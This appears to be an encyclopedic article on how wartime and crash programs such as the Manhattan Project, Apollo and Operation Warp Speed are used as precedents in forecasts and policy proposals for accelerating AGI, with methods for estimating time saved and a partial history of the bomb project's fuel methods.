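# Wartime and crash-program precedents for accelerating AGI development

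## What a crash program is and how to measure the time it saves

A crash program is a development effort whose organizers accept much higher cost and waste to finish sooner. American military engineers were using the word "crash" for rush orders of radar sets by 1940, and the best-known examples come from the Second World War and the decades after it. Forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI) often cite these programs as evidence that a determined government could bring AGI sooner. That argument depends on how much time the programs saved, which is hard to estimate reliably.

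AGI usually means an AI system that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived, or nearly so, with its new model Astra. George Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions and has not come yet by others. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. "Frontier AI" means the most capable models of the day and the companies that build them. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

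Four programs come up often in these arguments. The Manhattan Project, which ran from 1942 to 1946, built the first atomic bombs for a US government that feared Germany might build one. The Army Corps of Engineers managed the project, and the project's scientists tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945. British and American laboratories, including the Radiation Laboratory that opened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1940, developed wartime radar from the late 1930s to 1945. They built sets for both countries' armed forces that found aircraft, ships and submarines by radio echo.

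The Apollo program landed American astronauts on the Moon, first in July 1969 and last in December 1972. NASA ran it for the US government, which wanted to overtake the Soviet Union in space. Operation Warp Speed was the US government's 2020–2021 program to develop, manufacture and deliver Covid-19 vaccines for the American public. Federal agencies paid private companies for development, doses or both, and vaccination began in December 2020.

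The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $22 billion and that of Apollo at about $98 billion, both in 2008 dollars. Each took roughly 0.4 percent of American GDP in its most expensive year.

### Three baselines

The time a crash program saved has to be estimated. Its finish date is on record, but the date the same result would have come without it is not, and researchers can seldom repeat a development project under controlled conditions, as the economist F. M. Scherer (1966) observed in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*. Time saved on routine work is easier to judge because there are earlier jobs to compare with. Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989) recall in *The origins of CPM* that a scheduling method they had worked on in the 1950s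 cut the average time a chemical plant in Louisville stood idle for overhaul by about 25 percent. Plants shut down for overhaul repeatedly, so that saving could be measured against earlier shutdowns, but there was no earlier Moon landing to compare with the first.

Schedule compression is the time a program saved, or how much longer the same result would have taken without it. The baseline is the schedule used to measure that saving. Three kinds of baseline are in use, and each has its own bias.

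Planners write a program's own early forecast before they know the outcome, which is an advantage, but they have a stake in the forecast and can err in either direction. Careful engineers pad their estimates. When a DuPont team used a computer to replan the construction of a $10 million plant in 1958, it found that the builders could finish two months earlier at no extra cost. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, conceded that those two months might be no more than error or padding in the original estimate. People who want approval for a program are tempted to be optimistic instead, and an optimistic forecast makes even a fast program look late. The Manhattan Project's original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The project cost $2.2 billion over 1942 to 1946 and tested the bomb in the summer of 1945, so it saved no time when measured against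 its own first forecast.

Similar projects elsewhere give a baseline drawn from real events, but it is hard to find projects that are similar enough. Governments tend to launch crash programs where the science looks ripe, so the program would probably have beaten the average project even on an ordinary budget, and comparing the two overstates what the extra money achieved. Later projects can also copy from the pioneer, which shortens them and hides part of the time the pioneer saved. Cancelled projects have no finish date, so they drop out of the average, although they may be the best guide to what happens without a crash program.

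The remaining baseline is the argued counterfactual, in which a historian or participant reasons out what would have happened without the program. It is the only baseline that directly addresses the right question, but it also has the least evidence to check it against. A common mistake is to assume that without the program, no university, company or foreign government would have taken up the work as tools got better and cheaper, which inflates the estimated saving. Hindsight can make the saving look too small, because a solution seems obvious once somebody has found it. A useful counterfactual therefore specifies who would have done the work, with what money and from what date, so that a critic can dispute each part separately.

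### An invented project

With a baseline in hand, there are two ways to express the saving. Let T with be the time the program took and T without the time on the baseline schedule:

months saved = T without − T with

compression factor = T without ÷ T with

Suppose a government approves a program to build a new kind of engine, and the first one runs 40 months later. At approval, the program's managers had forecast 36 months. Comparable engines in other countries took 80 months on average. A historian argues that without the program the engine would have taken 140 months, because no company had a reason to pay for it.

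| Baseline | T without (months) | Months saved | Compression factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own forecast | 36 | −4 | 0.9 |
| Similar projects | 80 | 40 | 2.0 |
| Argued counterfactual | 140 | 100 | 3.5 |

Depending on the baseline, the program's 40 months of work ran four months late, doubled the speed of development, or delivered the engine more than eight years early. Each of these figures is of little use to a reader without its baseline.

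The starting date also affects the factor, but not the months saved, as long as both schedules start on the same day. Suppose scientists had spent 24 months on laboratory studies before the government approved the engine. If the clock starts with those studies, T with becomes 64 months and the historian's T without becomes 164. The saving is still 100 months, but the factor falls from 3.5 to about 2.6. If the clock starts ten months after approval, when the managers settle on a design, the factor rises to 4.3 (130 divided by 30). Someone can therefore inflate the factor by choosing a late starting date.

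Real programs can also have unclear start dates and boundaries. The Congressional Research Service dates Apollo from fiscal year 1960, when the first studies began, but Congress did not decide to fund it until 1961. Analysts also disagree about which activities belonged to the program, which is probably why NASA's website gave two totals for its cost, $19.4 billion and $25.4 billion.

The choice of starting date matters for AGI forecasts because a speedup factor measured from a program's approval covers only the work after approval, when much of the science was already in place. A forecaster who applies that factor to all the remaining years of AI research is assuming that those years will resemble that later phase.

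### The critical path

Extra money shortens a project only if it shortens the steps that determine the finish date. For example, a machine might need a special material and a casing. Engineers spend 4 months planning a plant to make the material, 14 months building it and 6 months running it, for a total of 24 months. At the same time, another group spends 8 months designing the casing and 10 months testing it, for a total of 18 months. Assembly takes 2 months and can't start until both parts are ready, so the machine is finished in month 26 at the earliest.

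The chain through the material plant is the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. It sets the earliest possible finish. GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, the US government auditor's guidance on schedules, has the same definition. If the managers pay to halve the casing tests, the machine still arrives in month 26, but if they pay to build the plant in 10 months instead of 14, it arrives in month 22. If they build the plant in 6 months, the material is ready after 16 months, but the casing takes 18, so the machine arrives in month 20. Cutting eight months from the plant saves the project only six because the casing has become the critical path. Kelley and colleagues found this effect as soon as they tried to speed up a schedule at the least cost. Shortening one critical job makes others critical, so saving each further month means shortening more jobs and spending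 more money.

Kelley and Walker gave every job two durations. The normal duration is the one at which the job costs least, and the crash duration is the shortest possible at any cost. For the DuPont plant, they calculated that after the two months that could be saved for nothing, another two would add only 1 percent to the direct cost, because only about a tenth of the jobs were critical and the rest did not need to be sped up. These savings were never tested, since DuPont did not use the team's schedules to run the construction, and a chemical plant is far more predictable than a first atomic bomb. Ordinarily, Walker recalled, managers who suspected a delay would throw manpower at the whole project, a habit he called "commonplace and stupid". A crash program's budget is therefore a poor guide to the time it saved, because much of the money may have gone to steps that were not delaying the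 project.

### Ways to shorten it

The obvious method is to put more people on a critical job, but the returns diminish, sometimes abruptly. Kelley and Walker mention a job that could use ten men but has room for only five.

When nobody knows which method will work, a program can pursue parallel approaches, trying several methods for the same step at once. In Scherer's example, ten approaches each have a 20 percent chance of success, so the chance that at least one works is 89 percent. A team that tries all ten at once pays for ten trials and has its answer after one period. Trying them one at a time and stopping at the first success reduces the average to about four and a half trials, but may take all ten periods.

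Parallel work can occasionally be cheaper as well as faster. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reviews the economist Richard Nelson's example of a hypothetical fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 percent chance of being a good design, which needs another 20 months and $50 million to complete, and a 60 percent chance of being a poor one, which needs another 50 months and $100 million. With one prototype, the expected time is 58 months and the expected cost is $90 million. With two built in parallel, the chance that both are poor is 36 percent, so the expected time falls to 50.8 months and the expected cost to $88 million.

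Scherer objected that Nelson had left out a slower alternative, in which the air force builds one prototype, drops it if it is poor and tries again, up to three times. This takes 65.7 months on average but costs only $80.4 million. Building two prototypes saves about 7 months compared with a single gamble and about 15 compared with trying one at a time. The time saved therefore depends on the baseline, even in an example where every probability is given. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) thought parallel approaches were most clearly worthwhile when the advance sought is large, the best alternative is uncertain and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

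Programs can also overlap stages by starting a later one, such as production, before the earlier one has finished. This leads to rework when the information the later team relied on changes. At-risk production is an extreme form of overlap in which a manufacturer makes the product before anyone knows that it works or has approved it, and someone agrees to bear the loss if it fails.

Priority for scarce resources matters when a shortage delays the critical path. Kelley and Walker report that one project's schedule called for 27 mechanics but only 8 were available, which lengthened the critical path by about 20 percent. A government that can redirect mechanics, steel or machine tools to a project can recover that time, at the expense of the projects that previously had priority. It helps to know which deliveries are critical. In the DuPont plan, only seven of the 156 design and equipment deliveries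 were, and the usual scheduling group had missed three of them.

Reducing waiting time may be the cheapest method. Kelley and Walker included the authorization of funds as a job in their diagrams because some work cannot start until someone signs for it. When that approval is on the critical path, an official who signs in a day instead of three months shortens the path, just as a new factory can.

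This may be part of why not everyone accepts that speed costs more. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile program, insisted to economists in the early 1960s that the fastest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer attributed this view to overhead, because a project that drags on keeps paying for its offices and standing staff. On Scherer's account, both views can be right. A slow project can save both time and money by cutting delay that only adds overhead, but once that delay is gone, each further month saved costs extra.

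## How AGI forecasters and scenario writers use the precedents

Writers on AGI often mention the Manhattan Project and Apollo, but they seldom ask how much time those programs saved. Some cite the programs to predict that governments will act late and then on a huge scale. Others use them as a limit on what anyone would spend, a budget to convert into computing power, or a model for how the government should organize the work. Fewer estimate how much sooner a crash program would bring AGI, and the most detailed estimate does not depend on how fast the historical programs were.

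### Governments that act late

The best-known prediction of late government action is "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He expected the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. Aschenbrenner called this mainly a prediction, although he also argued that no alternative was acceptable.

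He drew on two episodes. In early March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within a few weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP.

The other episode is the slow start of the atomic bomb program. The physicist Leo Szilard saw the possibility of a bomb before most of his colleagues and drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. The government responded by forming an advisory committee on uranium, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, about $135,000 today. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable. The American committee ignored the British report for months, and the full-scale effort began only in December. Szilard believed that slow officials had delayed the project by at least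 a year.

Szilard's claim of a lost year is weak evidence that crash programs save time. He was arguing a counterfactual, and he had been pressing officials to move faster. His claim is also about when the program started, not how fast it ran afterwards. If Szilard was right, a few thousand dollars in 1939 might have saved as much time as a far larger sum later, because Fermi's experiments were holding up everything else. That is a good reason to fund neglected research early, but it helps little in judging what a huge budget would do for research that is already well funded.

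The Covid episode also shows how quickly a government can make a decision. Lockdowns and relief payments need no research, so the speed with which Congress paid for them is a poor guide to how quickly a government could develop a new technology.

Aschenbrenner wanted a government project mainly because he doubted that startups could keep their models from Chinese spies and did not want private chief executives to command what he saw as a decisive weapon. He also expected the project to put the economy on a wartime footing, make hundreds of millions of AI chips and build a trillion-dollar computing cluster in record time, but he did not estimate how many months this would save. The big speedup in his timeline comes from AI systems that take over AI research and make a decade's progress in a year.

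He also assumed that alarmed officials would want to build AGI. By late 2026, several lab leaders and members of Congress instead wanted the government to have the power to slow or block AI development, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) and Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

### A ceiling on spending

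Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used the precedents in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) to estimate how much anyone could spend on AI. She wanted to know when someone could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that brings about major social and economic change. Her model combined an estimate of the computing required, based on comparisons with biology such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, with forecasts of chip prices, algorithmic progress and the most that anyone would pay for the computing in a single training run.

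Cotra based her spending estimates for the years up to 2040 on company finances, as Hadshar documents in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. She assumed a $1 billion training run in 2025. The largest AI companies each held more than $50 billion in cash, and she thought one of them might borrow another $100 billion to $500 billion, so she guessed that a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project by 2040. The whole project might cost two to ten times as much as the computing for the final training run, so she allowed $100 billion for that run. Spending on the run would have to double about every two years to reach that level by 2040.

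Cotra also needed a long-run limit on training spending, which she based on the crash programs. By her figures, the Manhattan Project cost 1.7 percent of one year's GDP over five years, or 0.34 percent a year, and Apollo cost 3.6 percent over its four peak years, or 0.9 percent a year. (The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo's most expensive year at only 0.4 percent, probably because it leaves out the rest of NASA.) She assumed that spending on a single training run could reach about 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP and would then grow only as fast as that economy.

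Cotra's cap of 1 percent of GDP is less cautious than it looks, because she compared a single training run with whole programs. By her ratio of project cost to run cost, a run costing 1 percent of GDP would be part of a project costing 2 to 10 percent. The low end is close to the Manhattan Project's total, and the high end is nearly three times Apollo's.

The cap also has little effect on forecasts that AGI will arrive early. One percent of American GDP is already about $300 billion, three times what Cotra expected a training run to cost in 2040, so on her schedule spending would reach the cap only some years after 2040.

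How fast spending rises matters much more. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. The median answers of those who answered the relevant questions implied that spending on the largest training run would double every 8.4 years after 2024, compared with every 2.5 years in Cotra's forecast. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers on spending, chip prices and algorithms into Cotra's model, the median date for TAI moved from about 2050 to about 2090, and the spending answers contributed most to the change.

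Forecasters with low estimates mostly multiplied current costs by a modest amount, while those with high estimates looked at company budgets and the cost of past megaprojects as a share of GDP. The modest multiples soon proved too small. By 2023, a company had already spent more on one training run than the superforecasters' median forecast of $35 million for the end of 2024.

Cotra's forecast, centered on the 2050s, also no longer seems plausible, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. It says current views range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. If AGI does come that soon, a spending cap of 1 percent of GDP will hardly affect the date unless spending rises much faster than Cotra assumed.

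### A budget converted into compute

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, worked out what a budget on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo would buy. They imagined the US government starting a project that pools private computing resources and whose spending on computing reaches a share of GDP similar to that of either program at its peak.

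By their figures the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of GDP at its peak, which would be about $122 billion today. NASA took about 0.8 percent at the peak of Apollo, or $244 billion today. Berg and Ho use the larger sum and suppose that the government spends it every year for three years. The rest is multiplication:

| Step | Figure | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | 0.8 percent of GDP | $244 billion a year |
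| Share that goes to hardware | 0.8 | $195 billion a year |
| Three years of purchases, with chips improving 30 percent a year | 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 | equal to $779 billion of today's chips |
| Price-performance of an H100, a leading Nvidia AI chip | 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second per dollar | 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP per second |
| Length of the training run | 100 days (8.64 million seconds) | 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP |
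| Share of the chips' top speed in practice | 0.4 | 5.9 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Gain from lower-precision arithmetic | 2 | 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP |

The multiplication is correct, but Berg and Ho then wrongly call 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Their own figure for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, gives a ratio of about 5,600. A ratio of 10,000 fits their headline estimate, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That run would be about 500 times the size of the largest run up to mid-2025.

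They made a second estimate that does not use the precedents. For this, they extended the trend in American purchases of Nvidia's AI hardware. Buyers would add an average of about $230 billion of hardware a year to the $99 billion already in the country, for a total equal to 27 million H100 chips. Berg and Ho say these could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, so with the same allowances for practical speed and precision as in the table, the 100-day total is closer to 1.9 × 10^29, which is near their headline figure.

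The second estimate fits poorly with the Apollo analogy, because American buyers were already on course to spend about as much on AI hardware as an Apollo-sized program would. The program in this calculation therefore adds little money. It changes who controls the chips and how many of them are used in a single training run.

Berg and Ho put the result of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP "around 2 years ahead of schedule". The schedule is an Epoch projection in which the largest training run grows fourfold every year until the end of the decade. A rough check can start from the largest run they mention, about 4 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3, xAI's early 2025 model. At fourfold yearly growth, the largest run would reach 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP after 4.1 years, 2 × 10^29 after 4.5 years and 3 × 10^29 after 4.8 years. A government run of one of these sizes at the end of 2027 would therefore be about 1.2, 1.6 or 1.9 years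 early, which puts "around 2 years" at the top of the range.

The choice of precedent makes little difference. Fourfold yearly growth means a doubling every six months, so using the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, which is half of NASA's, would reduce the time saved by six months.

Much of the time saved would come from pooling the companies' chips. Berg and Ho estimate that this alone would move AI scaling forward by about a year, because it would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power. At fourfold yearly growth, that increase would otherwise take 1.0 to 1.2 years. The rest of the saving seems to come from using a larger share of the pooled chips for a single training run than companies normally do.

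Berg and Ho's calculation uses the share of GDP spent on the Manhattan Project and Apollo at their peaks, not how quickly they succeeded. If Apollo had reached the Moon in 1975 after the same peak spending, the result would be the same. The calculation estimates training compute, not whether more compute would bring AGI sooner.

The precedents play a small part in Berg and Ho's discussion of electricity. The 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7. An earlier Epoch report had found that power plants of more than 3 gigawatts take about five years to build. Berg and Ho thought the government could avoid this delay by concentrating gas plants that companies already planned to open in 2027, with a total capacity of 8.8 gigawatts. It could put the project's orders first under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, much as the Manhattan Project used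 its AAA priority rating. They did not estimate how much time that rating saved in the 1940s. Their example of very fast construction is a recent private project, xAI's Colossus cluster, which was built in just over 4 months, when 16 months would normally be very impressive.

They acknowledged the weaknesses of the estimate. They neither recommended nor predicted such a project, and they assumed ample money and political support. A war over Taiwan might prompt the government to start the project but also cut off its supply of chips. Heavy buying could push up chip prices.

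Berg and Ho's most important caveat is that some work has to happen in sequence. Before greatly increasing its training compute, a company usually does experiments and trial runs at intermediate sizes. They suspected that this was part of why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and effort than expected. If the trial runs determine the schedule, the finished model could still be late even if the chips arrived two years early.

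### A template for organization

Policy proposals mostly use the precedents as models of how to organize the work. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Commission advises Congress on relations with China, and all 12 of its members voted for the report. The report's definition of AGI is very strict, covering only systems that match or exceed humans across all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

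The Commission proposed that Congress let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and provide the money for them. It also proposed that the secretary of defense give AI-related goods a DX rating, the highest priority in the system that determines which orders suppliers must fill first.

Both measures could shorten the wait for yearly approvals and scarce equipment. But the recommendation includes no budget, target date or estimate of the time saved. The Commission also didn't identify a shortage or an approval that was delaying AGI, so it is impossible to tell whether either measure would speed up AGI development. The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication on AI and geopolitics, accused the Commission of calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence".

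Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accepted the idea of a national program but thought the Commission had picked the wrong precedent. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the research organization RAND, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They described the Manhattan Project as a secret military effort aimed at a single use, and Apollo as a public civilian effort that produced technologies with many uses. They expected AGI to be useful in so many fields that a country would gain most by applying it widely.

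They had two main objections to copying the Manhattan Project. First, they argued that a secret AGI project would make people as suspicious of AI as they are of nuclear power, which never lost its association with the bomb. Second, they argued that the United States might lose a race that depended on building data centers and power plants, since China is very good at building them. They noted that China was expanding its annual power generation five times as fast as the United States.

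Chessen and Martell's Apollo-style program would pay for AI education, help small businesses adopt AI, and fund safety research, national data collections and new power plants. It would also support technical approaches that companies neglect, in case current methods are not the best route to AGI. Very little of this is aimed at reaching AGI sooner, and some of it, such as education and help for small businesses, would probably not bring AGI closer at all. Chessen and Martell made no claim about how much time either historical program had saved.

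Major General Jake Kwon and the political scientist Benjamin Jensen proposed in *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the Army support AI development much as it had supported the Manhattan Project. Under General Leslie Groves, they wrote, Army engineers had in effect built whole cities at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos in less than two years, while Army counterintelligence officers guarded the secrets. For AI, Reserve and National Guard units could help build data centers and power plants, and teams of counterintelligence and cyber specialists could help companies protect them.

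Their figure of two years is the duration of a construction job, with no baseline for comparison. It is still relevant if construction delays AGI, and Kwon and Jensen gave a reason to think it does. They wrote that today's race "relies on known math and model architectures" and that progress comes from refinement, chips and scale. This is close to what the researchers Levin and Maas call runway, the stage at which the science is settled enough for a massively funded engineering project to build AGI.

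The proposal CSIS published depends on the claim that people already know how to build AGI, but it mentions this only in passing and gives no evidence. Chessen and Martell want to fund other technical approaches, which makes sense only if the question is still open. The two proposals therefore differ on this question, which matters much more than whether the program should resemble Apollo or the Manhattan Project.

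### How much sooner?

The economist and entrepreneur Sebastien Laye made the boldest claim about speed in a 2025 Washington Examiner opinion piece, *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*. He was "certain" that with the right coordination the United States could have AIR-10, an AI system that makes AI research ten times as fast, in one year. In a formal test, judges would compare ten weeks of work by researchers without modern AI to one week of work by another group using the system.

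Laye wanted the government to set definitions and benchmarks for AIR-10, fund a few ambitious projects, coordinate computing power and provide security. His evidence was that Operation Warp Speed had produced RNA vaccines in a year. He gave no reason why a research accelerator should take as long as a vaccine, and he did not estimate when AIR-10 would arrive without the program.

He also wrote, incorrectly, that a forecasting workshop had "confirmed" that a second Manhattan Project was not feasible. Anderson-Samways and Delaney ran the workshop for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, and reported the results in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025). They asked participants how likely a government-led project was to build and acquire the first AIR-10, assuming that somebody in the United States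 developed one by the end of 2035. The average answer was 34 percent, with an average 90 percent confidence interval of 11 to 61 percent. The policy experts averaged 40 percent and the forecasters 28 percent.

The participants thought the most likely form was a government-led consortium of several labs, at 14 percent, which Anderson-Samways and Delaney compared to the Manhattan Project. They gave a contract with one company 9 percent, a government lab and the nationalization of a company 4 percent each, and legal compulsion 3 percent. Laye was right that there was skepticism, since four participants expected the government to prefer a supporting role, but a one-in-three chance does not make a government project infeasible. The workshop also did not test his claim about speed, because the organizers did not ask how much sooner a government project would succeed.

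The workshop's organizers presented the precedents as evidence about who builds new technologies, showing participants 35 past American innovations in five groups. The government led 78 percent of the megaprojects, 63 percent of the ambitious science and engineering projects, 57 percent of the technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, 40 percent of the general-purpose technologies and 23 percent of the past advances in AI. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing these figures. The percentage that applies to AGI depends on which group it belongs to, and the workshop could not settle that.

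Four participants thought that AIR-10 might come within several years, before a slow-moving government could set up a project. This possibility weakens the case for a crash program, because the sooner companies would reach AIR-10 on their own, the less time a crash program could save.

Scenario writers can assume a speedup. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a policy exercise, participants learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. The designers wanted to see how American officials might respond, so the 12-month deadline is part of the setup, not a forecast.

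AI 2027, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, attaches numbers to almost everything but offers little basis for an estimate up to September 2027 in the story, because until then the American government only considers consolidation. In February the president's advisers talk him out of nationalizing OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, for fear of damaging a productive business. In August officials draft a plan to use the Defense Production Act to seize other companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent.

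Kokotajlo and colleagues do not estimate how much the plan would speed up OpenBrain, and in this part of the story they cite no crash program as a precedent for it. On the trend that Berg and Ho used, a 2.5-fold increase in computing takes about eight months.

The speedups in AI 2027 come from AI systems that do research. An early system doubles the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, its successor triples it, and by September 2027 the pace is about 50 times as fast. A shortage of computing power for experiments still limits the research, so the seized data centers would presumably help.

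China does centralize in the story, putting almost all of its AI computing power to work for one company, DeepCent, but this does not make up for having too few chips. DeepCent has only 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, which is the main reason it moves at half OpenBrain's pace.

The forecasts and scenarios described here hardly mention radar. Situational Awareness mentions it once, in a list of military technologies that later found civilian uses, and none of the calculations or proposals relies on it. This may be because wartime radar had no single dramatic finish, such as a bomb test or a Moon landing.

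### The argument they share

No one writer sets out the whole case for an AGI crash program, and some of them would reject parts of it. Put together, though, the pieces make an argument with six premises:

1. The historical crash programs finished much sooner than the same work would have finished without them.
2. They did so by means that a government can supply again, such as money, pooled resources, legal priority and a willingness to bear losses.
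3. AGI is a known target, so a large engineering effort can finish the job.
4. Private developers lack money or other resources that the government could add.
5. The steps that set the arrival date of AGI are ones that those resources can shorten, mostly the physical work of making chips and building data centers and power plants.
6. The government will start such a program in time and run it competently.

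Conclusion: a government crash program would bring AGI substantially sooner.

The writers mostly take the first premise for granted. Szilard's year is an estimate of the time lost to a late start, while the year for the vaccines and the two years for the atomic cities are how long each took. Kwon and Jensen assert the third premise, and Chessen and Martell leave it open. Berg and Ho's sales trend counts against the fourth, at least for money, and their worry about trial runs counts against the fifth. On the sixth, Aschenbrenner himself expected the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted".

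The argument can still support a modest conclusion if some premises fail. If private money is plentiful, for example, the fourth premise fails in that respect, but the government could still pool the chips that companies have bought separately. Berg and Ho estimate that this would make a given scale of training possible about a year sooner. Pooling doesn't depend on the first premise either, since it would work equally well if the Manhattan Project had saved no time. A forecaster who expects AGI to come many years sooner, based on what happened in the 1940s or 1960s, needs all six premises and a defensible number for the first.

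## The Manhattan Project and the pursuit of rival methods at once

American scientists tested the first atomic bomb about six and a half years after the discovery of nuclear fission, but the US government treated the bomb as urgent for only about half of that time. The project's leaders then pursued several rival methods at full scale because nobody could tell which would succeed first. A fair estimate of the time they saved has to separate the slow years before the government committed to the bomb from the fast years after.

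### From fission to the Trinity test

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium nuclei in Berlin by bombarding them with neutrons. Each split releases energy and a few neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Physicists soon realized that a fast enough chain reaction would make a bomb. The main difficulty was the fuel. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (variety of an element) that can sustain such an explosion. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is very hard to separate from uranium-235 because it is chemically identical and only slightly heavier.

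*The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official US Department of Energy history, describes a slow start. President Roosevelt's Uranium Committee first met on October 21, 1939, and through 1940 university scientists did most of the research, mainly with money from private foundations. In early 1941 chemists at Berkeley identified plutonium, a new element that a nuclear reactor can make from the plentiful uranium-238. Plutonium offered another route to a bomb, and ordinary chemistry could separate it from uranium. Even so, a National Academy of Sciences committee reported in May 1941 that a bomb would certainly not be ready before 1945.

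The British were ahead on theory. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a pound or two of nearly pure uranium-235 might explode if the chain reaction used fast neutrons. The Americans had been thinking about slow neutrons, which would have produced a fizzle. The British government set up the MAUD Committee to investigate. The MAUD Committee (1941) admitted that it had started "with more skepticism than belief", but concluded that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would make a practical bomb. It also warned that any considerable delay in starting would delay the bomb by the same amount.

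The philosopher Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, blames the Uranium Committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, for the months in which the committee ignored the British report. Briggs filed it without showing it to his scientists, and Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British program, had to fly over to find out why. In Gosling's account a draft reached Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, in July 1941, and Bush went to work on it immediately. (The museum that reproduces the report dates it to March 1941, but Gosling and Ord both place it in July.)

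Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on October 9. The president told him to move as fast as possible but to stop short of production. Roosevelt approved the effort on January 19, 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor, and in June he agreed to pursue four production methods at once. The Army took over construction that summer, but the project's first commander put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately. On September 17 the Army gave the job to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had built the Pentagon. Within two days he had moved to acquire the site and secured a higher priority for the project's materials.

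Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants on December 28, 1942. In the Trinity test on July 16, 1945, a plutonium bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on August 6 and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

| Starting point | Date | Months to the Trinity test |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of fission | December 1938 | 79 |
| First meeting of the Uranium Committee | October 21, 1939 | 69 |
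| Roosevelt tells Bush to explore a bomb | October 9, 1941 | 45 |
| Roosevelt approves the effort | January 19, 1942 | 42 |
| Roosevelt approves four methods | June 17, 1942 | 37 |
| Groves takes command | September 17, 1942 | 34 |
| Roosevelt approves full-scale plants | December 28, 1942 | 31 |

Counting from the last of these dates makes the project look faster than it was, because by then the engineers had chosen their processes and hired DuPont to build the plutonium plant. Gosling thinks the essential pieces were in place by January 1942. Ord starts the period of major commitment in September 1942, and his spending figures support that date. The government spent more than 100 times as much in the following three years as in the previous three. A reasonable estimate for the length of the crash program itself is therefore 34 to 42 months.

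### Four ways to make the fuel

A bomb needed fuel and a way to set it off. By the spring of 1942, scientists were seriously considering three ways to separate uranium-235, as well as producing plutonium. They had already rejected a fourth separation method, liquid thermal diffusion, but the project later revived it.

| Method | How it works | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | A magnetic field bends the path of lighter atoms more sharply, so collectors can catch them separately | Worked, at great expense |
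| Gaseous diffusion | Pumps push a uranium gas through porous barriers many times, and lighter molecules pass more readily | Barrier problems delayed it; production began in January 1945 |
| Centrifuge | A spinning cylinder throws heavier molecules outward | Cancelled in November 1942 |
| Liquid thermal diffusion | Lighter molecules gather near a hot wall and rise | Rejected in 1940, revived in 1944 |
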